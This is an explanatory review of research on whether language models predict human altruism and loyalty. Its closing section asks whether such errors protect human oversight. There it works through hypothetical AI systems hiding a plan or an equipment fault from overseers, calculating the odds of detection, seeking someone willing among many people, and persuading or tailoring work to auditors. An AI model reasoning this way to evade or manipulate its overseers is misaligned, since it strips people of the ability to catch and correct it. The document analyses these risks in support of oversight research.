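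In a test on people it hadn't seen, the classifier ranked a randomly chosen altruist above a randomly chosen non-altruist 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test set had only about 55 people, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 62% to 90%. The altruists answered the questions after they had acted, and the experience may have changed their answers.

The classifier may be even less useful for predicting loyalty. One of its best predictors was how quickly a person's generosity falls as the recipient becomes more distant:

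*v* = *V* / (1 + *kN*)

Here *v* is the amount of money someone would give up for another person, *V* is the amount before any reduction for distance, and *N* is the recipient's place on a list of the 100 people closest to the giver. A higher *k* means that generosity falls faster with distance. Suppose two people have a *V* of $80, but one has a *k* of 0.05 and the other 0.01. They would give up $76 and $79 for the closest person on their lists, and $13 and $40 for the hundredth. People with different values of *k* can therefore differ widely in how they treat near-strangers while hardly differing in how they treat a brother.

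Ordinary people's intuitions about altruists are also unreliable. Rhoads and colleagues asked two samples of about 200 Americans how altruists differ from the average person, and the participants were right about only one of six broad personality traits. Language models could have learned the same misconceptions in training.

Kidney donation offers more data, but researchers have mostly used AI to predict things other than who will donate. *A machine-learning approach to estimating public intentions* (Boadu, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2023) analysed survey answers from 14,278 people in England. About 51% would consider giving a kidney to a family member, 28% to a friend and 13% to a stranger. The paper's model predicted this stated willingness from facts such as age, sex and support for organ donation. Only about 1,000 people a year in the UK become living donors, partly because most people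 have no relative who needs a kidney.

*A Brief Review of Artificial Intelligence in Living Kidney Donation* (Nawar, Motter and colleagues, 2026) lists AI tools that predict whether a transplant will fail and how well the donor's remaining kidney will work, as well as tools that identify social media posts about donation or explain donation to patients. None of the listed tools predicts who will donate.

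### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would start with people who already face the choice. For example, researchers could recruit the relatives and close friends of patients who have just learned that they need a kidney. They would interview each person about their life and their relationship with the patient, and ask how likely they were to donate. A digital twin of each person would estimate the probability that they donate. The researchers would keep these forecasts secret to avoid influencing anyone's decision, and compare them with who donated over the next two years.

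The twin's forecasts would need to be more accurate than simpler ones, including the average donation rate, the rate for each type of relationship, the patient's own guess and what the person said they would do. The last comparison matters most, because a twin that only repeats stated intentions doesn't predict who will act on them.

The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a sacrifice. Some willing relatives will be medically unsuitable, so completing the medical assessment might be a better measure of willingness than having the operation. Others won't match the patient. Boadu and colleagues describe a UK scheme that lets such people donate to a shared pool instead, and a donation made this way for a relative's sake should count.

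If 500 people took part and 100 donated, a baseline that predicted nobody would donate would be 80% accurate. If a twin ranked a random donor above a random non-donor 70% of the time, that figure would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. This would be precise enough to show that the twin does better than chance, but not to distinguish it from a slightly better forecaster.

The same design would work for studying people who care for a parent for years. Researchers could recruit the adult children of people newly diagnosed with dementia and record how many hours of care each one provides. Far more people provide this care than donate a kidney, so the study could be smaller. Sudden rescues are much harder to study. Rhoads and colleagues estimate that researchers would have to follow hundreds of thousands or even millions of people for ten years or more to see enough extraordinary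 acts.

To separate loyalty from general generosity, the study should include several relatives of the same patient. The patient's need is then the same for all of them, while their bonds with the patient differ.

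## Why do the predictions go wrong, and are newer models better?

A study of kidney patients' relatives could measure how often an AI system's forecasts are wrong, but it couldn't explain why. Research on other kinds of choices suggests several reasons. The training that makes models helpful also makes them worse at predicting people, and this effect has grown in at least one family of models. Models also tend to predict that people will do what a careful or kind person would do, and they lack information about how people act under pressure. Newer models estimate average answers better, and training on people's real responses removes some of the errors. Choices that people make only once will remain hard to predict. Hardly any of this research involved people the participants loved, so conclusions about loyalty are mostly inference.

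### Training that makes models helpful

Binz and colleagues traced part of the problem to post-training. In May 2026 they released Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk", and pressed one key for real words and another for invented ones. The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the response the person made.

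Base models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) predicted people better than post-trained versions of the same models in almost every comparison. The average difference, in standard deviations, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, so post-training makes predictions only modestly worse in a typical experiment.

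Overconfidence worsens a model's score even when it leaves the model's top choice unchanged, but it is not the whole problem. Binz and colleagues found that base models and their post-trained versions differed in how often their top choices matched people's responses, so post-training must also change which answer a model rates as most likely.

The damage was greatest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts and mistakes from text, and that post-training then overwrites them by rewarding correct answers. The question of whether to report a brother has no agreed correct answer, but developers may still prefer some answers to others.

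The gap between base and instruction-trained models was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so the wider gap doesn't prove that the newest Qwen assistant predicts people worse than the oldest. If the base model improved by 0.30 while the gap grew by 0.14, the assistant would still have improved by 0.16. The trend comes from one family of freely available models, and the largest commercial assistants may differ.

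### Too much calculation

Suppose people can choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, but many people prefer the certain $5. A forecaster that assumes people maximise expected value would predict that nearly everyone gambles.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested this on 9,831 choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. They asked five models, all from 2024 or earlier, to predict what a participant would choose. These are the results when the models reasoned step by step before answering:

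| Forecaster | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the choice that has the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| A perfect forecaster | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The last row follows from people's own choices, which had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. GPT-4o's forecasts followed expected value far more closely than those choices did. They also followed it much more closely than Llama-3-70B's forecasts, but were no closer to what people chose.

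Reasoning had benefits as well as drawbacks. When GPT-4o answered immediately, its correlation with people's choices was only 0.48, and GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. Reasoning raised GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with people from 0.60 to 0.64 but slightly increased its average squared error, probably partly because the reasoned forecasts were all-or-nothing. If 60% of people choose a gamble, a forecast that everyone will choose it is right about the majority but off by 40 percentage points. Oddly, when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what people chose.

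Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn to overestimate how rational people are because writers and editors remove mistakes from books and articles. People make a similar error about each other. In a second experiment, models inferred a person's preferences from that person's choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, and both the model and the participants treated the chooser as rational. A forecast that assumes too much rationality can therefore convince a human reader and still be wrong.

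These gambles affected only the chooser's own money. The study shows that models overestimate how much people calculate, which is different from overestimating how selfish they are. For example, a sister who works out how best to hide her brother from the police is calculating, but not for her own benefit.

Evidence on whether newer models are less prone to this is mixed. Bini and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. The models gave their own answers rather than predicting people's. More advanced models answered more like humans when the task concerned preferences, but often answered rationally when it concerned beliefs. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, write that the most advanced models often become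 hyper-rational on economic tests. Anna's choice about her brother involves both preferences and beliefs, since it depends on how much she cares about him and how likely she thinks he is to go to prison.

### Too much kindness

In other studies, models erred in the opposite direction. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected the instructions for 108 dictator games from 12 countries. For each game, they asked GPT-4 to estimate how 1,000 people in that country would choose. In the 94 standard games, people gave away 30.6% of the money on average, while GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. Its estimate was too high in 74 of these games.

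For 41 of the games, the researchers could compare the full range of choices:

| Choice | Share of people | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 correctly identified the three most popular choices, but it predicted that two and a half times as many people would give everything as did. In eight more games, where players could also take money from the other person, GPT-4 predicted that they would give money on average, but they took it.

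Six more games offered the same all-or-nothing choice, described with different verbs. When the verb was "boost", 5% of people gave the money away, and when it was "steal", 29% did. GPT-4 predicted 37% and 55%. Both figures were far too high, but the predicted increase of 18 points was fairly close to the actual 24. GPT-4 missed some of the other effects of wording.

These figures come from a 2024 draft. The published version, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), reports the same "optimistic bias" in GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so the results can't show whether the bias has since faded.

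Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found excessive altruism in a wider range of situations. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the researchers gave 285 Americans and four models 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the conflicts, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did. According to the study's abstract, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, the models had to emulate people's decisions or advise on them. The result is only partly about prediction, because emulating people's decisions is close to predicting them but giving advice is not.

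The same study found that models favoured inaction more than people did, and tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant. Both biases could distort a test of loyalty. A model that favours inaction might predict that Anna will keep quiet about her brother's crime, and this would look like a prediction based on her loyalty. The same model might predict that a mother will stay outside a burning house while her child is inside. A good test would therefore include loyal acts that require doing something and loyal acts that require doing nothing, and would ask both "Do people report it?" and "Do people keep quiet about it?"

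Dolan reports that these two biases were strong in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 and absent from its base model, which suggests that they came from post-training. Capraro and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback may have contributed to GPT-4's optimistic predictions about people, but they couldn't confirm it.

### How a model can be both too rational and too kind

The two errors may have the same origin. Post-training may reward models for giving the textbook answer to a choice between gambles, which is to maximise expected value, and the socially approved answer to a choice about sharing money, which is to be generous. If so, their forecasts of what people will choose might drift towards those answers. This explanation fits the evidence, but none of these studies tested it directly.

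One result that fits less easily comes from Park and colleagues, whose digital twins also predicted choices in a dictator game. The researchers blamed the twins' failures in their money games on hyper-rationality. They used a much newer model than GPT-4 and gave it information about each player, so either difference might matter. To correct a model's forecasts, a researcher would have to measure the direction of its error each time.

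Predictions about loyalty could be similarly wrong whether a forecaster assumes that people are purely self-interested or that they value everyone's welfare as much as their own. In Levy and Lo's experiment, people said how much they would pay for someone else to receive a $50 gift, and they offered more for a brother than for a stranger. A forecaster making the first assumption would predict $0 for each, and one making the second would predict up to $50 for each, so neither would predict the higher offers for a brother.

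Even a moderate overestimate of people's generosity to strangers can make a model underestimate loyalty. Suppose people give 60% of a sum to a brother and 30% to a stranger. If a model is right about the brother but overestimates the stranger's share by 12 points, as GPT-4 did on average, it would predict a gap of 18 points instead of 30.

The evidence for this flattening is mixed. In Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, models' own choices shifted less than people's when a family member replaced a stranger. But when Kim's team asked models what people do, the answers changed a great deal depending on how close the relationship was. The size of that change is uncertain because the models could only answer yes or no. Comparing models' percentage estimates with a survey about both brothers and strangers would show whether the flattening is real.

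### Answers drawn towards an ideal

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, offer a more general account. They argue that a model's answer mixes what is typical with what is ideal. In one example, GPT-4 put the average time a person spends watching television at 3.5 hours a day and the ideal at 2 hours. When the researchers asked for the first number that came to mind, it answered 2.5. The answer had moved two-thirds of the way from the average to the ideal:

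(3.5 − 2.5) / (3.5 − 2) = 0.67

If the same thing happened with reporting a brother, a model that estimated the real rate at 50% and the ideal rate at 90% would answer about 77%.

The evidence is weaker than this example suggests. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft, reports that GPT-4's first number fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 questions. But many of those numbers were close to 3 regardless of the question, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. A model that answered 3 to every question would have landed on the ideal side 26 times.

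Another experiment in the draft is more convincing. The researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 a list of how many hours 100 people spent on it, with a grade for each. More hours earned a better grade in some versions and a worse one in others. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in every version, but its first number moved towards the hours with better grades.

So a model may be able to state what is typical and still answer differently when a researcher asks it to respond spontaneously. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) concerns a related problem, in which a model can describe how people's answers vary but fail to reproduce that variation when it answers the question many times.

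Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, found the same in moral judgements. They had models answer each question 500 times as if each answer came from a different person. They also asked the models directly what share of people would choose each answer, or how much people's answers would vary. The direct questions generally captured human disagreement better, although the best wording depended on the model. A researcher who wants to know how many people would report a brother should therefore ask for a percentage instead of having a chatbot answer as 500 different people, which removes some of the error without a better model.

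### What a description leaves out

Even a model without these faults would have to work from what it knows about a person. To test whether personal information improves predictions, Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers to the Psych-201 transcripts. The effect was negligible, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It remained negligible in experiments on how behaviour changes with age, where knowing a participant's age ought to help. This may be because the transcripts already contain the person's earlier responses from the same session, which are probably a better guide to the next response than age or nationality.

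Demographic facts also helped little in Dillion and colleagues' study. They gave Llama-3.3-70B profiles of 16,000 people in 32 countries and asked it to predict each person's answers to 36 questions about family and gender roles. The predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the real answers. Even this probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the calculation pools all the questions, and a model can raise the correlation by learning which statements most people agree with.

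Park and colleagues' long interviews helped predict survey answers but not choices with money, perhaps because people describe their opinions more accurately than they describe how they act when something is at stake.

Pressure can widen the difference. In Swann and colleagues' experiment, a ten-second limit made weakly fused students far less willing to die for the group. A model working from a calm two-hour interview would have little reason to expect such a drop. It might do better with a record of what someone has done under pressure before, such as whether Anna lied to their parents to protect her brother or drove across the country when he was ill.

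People's messages, bank records and location histories contain some of this information. A system with access to them might predict loyalty better than today's digital twins, even with the same underlying model. Studies of digital twins have mostly relied on what people say about themselves, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

### Is a model's confidence a useful warning?

An unreliable forecaster is still useful if it can identify which of its forecasts to trust. In June 2026, Dillion and colleagues tested whether three GPT models could do this, using 144 short moral scenarios. A sample of 727 Americans rated how moral or immoral each scenario was, from −4 to 4. The models gave their own ratings, which the researchers treated as predictions of the human average. The models also rated their confidence and estimated how much people would disagree.

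| Model | Average squared error | Correlation between confidence and the model's own error | Correlation between confidence and human disagreement | Correlation between estimated and actual disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.92 | −0.21 | −0.22 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.37 | 0.20 | −0.32 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | −0.02 | −0.44 | 0.53 |

Large negative numbers in the third column would mean that confidence was a good guide to error, with smaller errors where confidence was higher. GPT-5's confidence was almost unrelated to its error, and GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident where its predictions were further from the human average.

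The models were better at recognising when people disagree, and GPT-5 was the best of the three. GPT-5 also tended to estimate the full spread of people's answers more accurately when it was more confident, with correlations of −0.33 to −0.40 between confidence and error. A model like this might correctly predict that people are divided over reporting a brother. But if it estimated that 40% would report him when the true figure was 60%, its confidence would probably not reveal the error.

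A warning that people will disagree is still useful to someone forecasting individuals. The modal baseline is hard to beat when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because it is seldom wrong, but when people are divided, a forecast about Anna has to depend on what the model knows about her. However, these scenarios tested moral judgements, and a model may be worse at recognising when people will *act* differently.

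### Are newer models better?

Newer models are better at predicting average moral judgements. The correlation between the models' ratings and the human averages rose from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. But errors can be sizeable even when the correlation is high. GPT-5's squared error of 1.00 corresponds to a typical miss of about one point on the nine-point scale. When Dillion and colleagues split the human participants into two random halves, the halves' averages differed by only 0.23 points. GPT-5, the most capable model, was also less accurate than the much smaller Qwen-3-32B, which had a squared error of 0.57.

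Newer models don't necessarily weigh considerations as people do, either. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choose between standard and premium products. All of them chose the premium product more often when the shopper was treating herself than when she was making a routine purchase, as people had in earlier studies. The researchers were testing the theory that this happens because a treat makes people care less about price and more about quality, but only 26% of the combinations of model and situation showed both changes. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably give more human-like results.

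Sun and colleagues had the models make choices rather than predict other people's, and compared those choices with a theory and earlier findings instead of a new survey. Their result still suggests one way predictions of loyalty could fail. A model may correctly expect people to be more protective of relatives but weigh the downsides of protecting them differently than people do. Its predictions would then go wrong when those downsides changed, just as a forecaster's would if they misunderstood why Williams's husband saves his wife.

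The evidence is more encouraging for forecasting the results of experiments. Saxena and colleagues cite "Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments" (Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, *Nature*, 2026) as evidence that these predictions can remain accurate for studies published after a model's training data ends. If so, models aren't simply remembering the results. But these predictions are about average effects. A model might forecast how much an essay on fairness changes people's willingness to report a relative, as in Waytz and colleagues' study, without being able to predict who will change their mind.

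**Training on human behaviour.** Centaur (Binz and others, *Nature*, 2025) is a language model fine-tuned on Psych-101, a set of responses from psychology experiments and the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On new tasks, Centaur predicted people better by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This gain is larger than the average loss from any of the three kinds of ordinary post-training, which suggests that later training hurts prediction only when it rewards something other than being human-like. Centaur also lacked the two biases that Cheung's team found in chatbots.

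There are reasons for caution. The gain has a standard error of 0.10, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.5. Binz is the first author of both the *Nature* paper and the Psych-201 paper, so tests by other groups would be valuable. A fine-tuned model might also rely on habits that participants show in many experiments, such as repeating their last response, and ignore the task description. Researchers could test for this by changing the instructions so that people would answer differently and checking whether the model's predictions change too. The new tasks were also still psychology experiments, where participants rarely have much to lose.

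Saxena and colleagues tested decision models, a newer kind of system that gives a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. They compared ten of them with eight language models on a survey about household spending, five economic games, and an experiment in which real applicants for call-centre work chose between two jobs. In all three settings, the four most capable decision models matched the spread of people's answers better than the language models did. In the spending survey, most of the language models did worse than a forecast that gave every answer the same probability.

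In the job experiment, the share of applicants who chose an office job rose gradually as its pay increased compared with the same job done from home. Most language models missed this gradual change and switched abruptly from one job to the other. They could make a similar error when predicting decisions about loyalty. The share of people who would report a brother for stealing probably climbs slowly as the amount rises from $10 to $10,000, but a language model might predict that nobody reports him below some amount and everybody does above it. A decision model would be more likely to predict a gradual rise.

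A model can match the spread of answers in a group without any information about individuals. In the economic games, the language models were better than the decision models at giving typical answers, and people's choices were sometimes spread so evenly that random guessing matched the spread well. The human data also all predated the models, so some of it may have been in their training data. Decision models are a promising way to estimate how many people would protect a brother, but the study offers no evidence that they can identify which people would.

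### Errors that better models may not remove

Some of the errors described above look fixable. Researchers can use base models, train on human choices, ask for percentages, and collect answers about brothers as well as strangers. These steps should improve estimates of what most people do and how much closeness matters.

Predicting one person is harder, because people may not have decided in advance. Suppose that, on everything anyone could know beforehand, half of a group have a 90% chance of keeping quiet about a brother's crime and the other half have a 30% chance. The modal baseline is to predict that everyone keeps quiet, which is right 60% of the time. A forecaster who knew each person's exact chance would predict silence for the first half and a report for the second:

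0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80

No forecaster with the same information, however advanced, could be right more than 80% of the time on average. The other 20% depends on things that haven't happened yet, such as whether the brother apologises or the police call at a bad moment.

This limit rises as the forecaster gets closer to the decision and learns more. A system that could read the messages between Anna and her brother on the night of the crime might predict her choice much better than one that had interviewed her a year earlier. Either better models or better information can improve forecasts, but for decisions made under pressure, better information may matter more.

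Researchers can't estimate the limit by retesting people on a choice they make only once. If Anna keeps quiet, that is consistent with a forecast of 60% and with one of 99%, and her case alone doesn't show which was better. Researchers can only check such forecasts over many people. If a model gives 100 people a 70% chance of staying silent, the share who do so has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With 20 people, the margin is about 20 points, so the forecast could easily pass even if the true rate were 55%.

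Because extreme sacrifices are rare, it is hard both to train a model on them and to find out whether the training worked. The way around this is to train the model on small acts of loyalty, which are common, and use it to predict large ones. Centaur's gain on new tasks shows that some learning carries over from one kind of choice to another. But Park and colleagues' twins did well on surveys and badly on games, and in the experiment with caged mice, people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict who pressed the button.

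How widely this approach works depends on whether people who are loyal in small things are also loyal when loyalty requires a great sacrifice. The proposed study of kidney patients' relatives could help answer this. Before anyone came forward as a donor, researchers could record how often each relative had lent the patient money, driven them to appointments or taken time off work for them, and then test whether those favours predicted who completed the medical assessment.

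## Do these errors make human oversight more robust?

If AI systems can't tell what Anna will do about her brother, they may also misjudge the people who check their work. At present, such mistakes probably give human oversight some protection against a system trying to get around it, mainly when the system's plan depends on what one particular person will do and a wrong guess would expose it. But a system can influence people without predicting them individually, and some errors about loyalty would make it more likely to try to get around oversight. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether misjudging overseers makes an AI system safer, so both sides rely on argument and related experiments.

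### The argument for "yes"

Suppose an AI system is hiding a plan its overseers would want to stop, and the plan will succeed only if five people each do what the system expects. If each forecast has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five will be right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If each has a 95% chance, the plan will still fail almost a quarter of the time. The system may not know which forecasts to doubt, since GPT-5's confidence was almost unrelated to its errors about average moral judgements. If getting caught would have serious consequences, a system with unreliable forecasts has good reason not to try.

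Poor knowledge of people could also make a system's work easier to check. The essay *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the hypothetical example of people using an advanced AI system to design a city's transit network and then reviewing the design. A system that knows little about the reviewers can't tailor the design to please them, so their approval is better evidence that the design is good. The essay compares a system that models people to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of how well the student knows the subject.

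As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the designs are good, and the reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design then has an 82% chance of being good. If the system learns enough about the reviewers to get 70% of its bad designs approved, that chance falls to 56%.

The essay also argues that a system with accurate models of people is close to one that uses those models to manipulate them. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a discussion of this idea between two AI safety researchers. In it, Rohin Shah said the main safety reason to avoid human models is that a system that never learned much about people is less likely to manipulate them.

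Loyal overseers may also be hard to bribe or frighten. The best evidence concerns "sacred values", such as a homeland or a religion, which people refuse to trade for material gain. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* describes these values as highly stable and hard for others to influence. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, a brain-imaging study of people who supported the militant group Lashkar-et-Taiba, cites earlier findings that rewards and penalties have less effect when sacred values are at stake. *What Sustains Wars* warns that trying to buy off or punish devoted fighters could backfire. A system that expected everyone to act in their own interest would misjudge such people. However, this research is about violent conflict, and an engineer's attachment to colleagues or the public may be much weaker.

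### When errors about individuals matter

AI systems make their largest errors about individuals, but they can already predict general tendencies, which is enough for some plans. Suppose a system needs any one of 20 people to agree to something improper, and each has a 20% chance of agreeing. If it asks all of them, there is a 99% chance that at least one agrees, so it doesn't need to predict which one.

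But people who refuse may also report the request. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of agreeing, a 40% chance of refusing quietly and a 40% chance of refusing and reporting it. If the system asks people one at a time, it has only a one-in-three chance of getting an agreement before a report (20 / (20 + 40)). A system that could identify a willing person in advance would avoid most of this risk. Errors in predicting individuals therefore protect oversight when people notice and report failed attempts, but offer little protection when a failed attempt has no consequences for the system.

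If loyal people are hard to bribe, they are also easier to predict, which is a different problem for the argument. A system that correctly predicts an overseer would refuse any bribe has no reason to offer her one, so in her case accurate prediction prevents the attempt. A defender of the argument can answer that uncertainty extends this protection to her colleagues, because a system that can't tell her apart from people who would take the bribe risks approaching her by mistake. This is a good answer, but it fails once the system can tell them apart.

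Loyalty also gives others a way to pressure someone. An overseer who would turn down money for herself might comply if her child's medical treatment depended on it.

### Errors that make a system more cautious or bolder

Suppose a system that manages a hospital's equipment has developed a fault. In this invented case, hiding the fault is worth 1 unit to the system if it works and costs it 4 units if someone reveals the fault. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected gain is

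*p* − 4(1 − *p*)

which is positive only if *p* is above 80%. A nurse called Sara knows about the fault, and the system can hide it only if she keeps quiet. The system underrates loyalty in both of the following situations:

| Situation | Forecast chance of silence | True chance of silence | What the system does | What it would do with an accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the fault would expose a mistake by Sara's best friend | 60% | 85% | Reports the fault itself | Hides the fault |
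| The fault endangers Sara's mother, but speaking up could cost Sara her job | 90% | 50% | Hides the fault | Reports the fault itself |

In the first situation, the system doesn't predict that Sara will protect her friend, so it is too cautious to try. In the second, it predicts that she will protect her job, so it hides the fault, even though the true expected gain from hiding it is −1.5. Half the time, Sara stays silent and her mother remains in danger. In this second case, a system that predicted loyalty better would have been safer.

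The bold system does get caught half the time, which warns the hospital not to trust it. That warning would be a benefit if the fault were minor and the hospital learned from it, but it wouldn't justify the risk if the first successful attempt could kill a patient. People also can't choose which error they get, because models sometimes predict too much self-interest and sometimes too much generosity.

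### Loyalty that keeps people quiet

Sara's silence about her friend is a problem whether or not the system predicts it, because oversight depends on people reporting what they see. The whistleblowing studies found that people are less willing to report those they feel close to. This applies to AI because a system's misbehaviour is often also someone's mistake, such as a friend's decision to skip a test, so reporting the misbehaviour can mean reporting the friend.

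Loyalty can also help oversight when the overseer is attached to the people in danger, as Sara is to her mother. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the overseer is closer to the people a report would harm or to the people silence would harm. In most workplaces, the overseer knows the person who made the mistake but not the people at risk. Those studies were about human wrongdoers, though, and people may feel freer to report a machine when no colleague would be blamed.

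### Systems that are trying to help

Errors about loyalty also affect systems that are working as their developers intended. An AI system arranging care for an elderly woman might assume that her daughter would be glad to hand everything over to a paid carer. If the daughter sees caring for her mother as her own duty, the system will make a plan she doesn't want. People then have to find and correct such mistakes, which takes time they could spend looking for dangerous ones.

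A wrong guess about someone can be worse than no guess. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested written appeals for donations and found that those written for a different kind of person than the recipient consistently did worse than generic ones.

The system could ask the daughter what she wants instead of predicting it. That works for a care plan, but not in an emergency or when a patient can't communicate. People also leave out things they care about when they describe a task. *Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges this difficulty and says it isn't obvious how to make good use of a system that doesn't model people.

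When people supervise how an AI system reasons, the system is likely to learn what satisfies them, and preventing that might mean giving up the supervision. This is the main argument against keeping AI systems ignorant of people, because such supervision could greatly improve safety.

According to the essay, developers should model people very well if doing so is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. Today's language models fall between these two options, because they have learned a great deal about people from text but still make large errors about individuals. This makes them capable of persuading people but not of helping them reliably.

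### Persuasion without prediction

The argument for "yes" assumes that a system would have to plan around what its overseers will do, but the system might instead try to change their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and humans competed to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000.

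The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them by a further 4.6 points. The researchers told every model to persuade by providing information. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can supply. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

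The advantage extended to real donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But even a brief change of mind could affect an overseer's one-time decision, such as whether to approve a new system. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems could influence the people who audit them, but their experiments didn't include any auditors.

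Persuasion is much weaker when a chatbot has to hide it in ordinary conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 people use a custom chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

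| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

This is partly because the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic. Even for people who received the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

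This is reassuring about ordinary users but less so about overseers. An overseer's job is to read what AI systems report about their own work, which gives a system a chance to persuade them every day. Suspicion may not be enough to protect them. People in the open conversation were far more likely than those in a neutral chat to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still changed their views.

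Hidden persuasion may also work better when people are making an immediate choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI assistant. A fifth of the books were secretly sponsored, and persuasion by the assistant nearly tripled how often people chose one. Approving a routine request may be more like choosing a book than changing one's politics.

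The first of two good replies on behalf of human oversight is that changing what people think doesn't reliably change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI conversations raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but found no sign of a correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. So a system that convinces an overseer that a product is safe may still fail to get her to sign off on it.

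The other reply is that the debaters and fundraisers who lost to AI were strangers to the people they talked to. The researchers who tested them point out that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. An overseer might discount an AI's 37 claims because a friend on her team told her something is wrong. Her loyalty would then protect oversight whether or not the AI had predicted it.

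### How much personal information adds

The largest experiments suggest that persuasion depends very little on knowing each person well, so errors about individuals probably offer little protection against it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people. Using information about the person, such as their initial opinion and the reasons they gave for it, added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the effect, and never more than 1 point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be persuasive. Argyle (2025) likewise found no evidence that tailored messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one.

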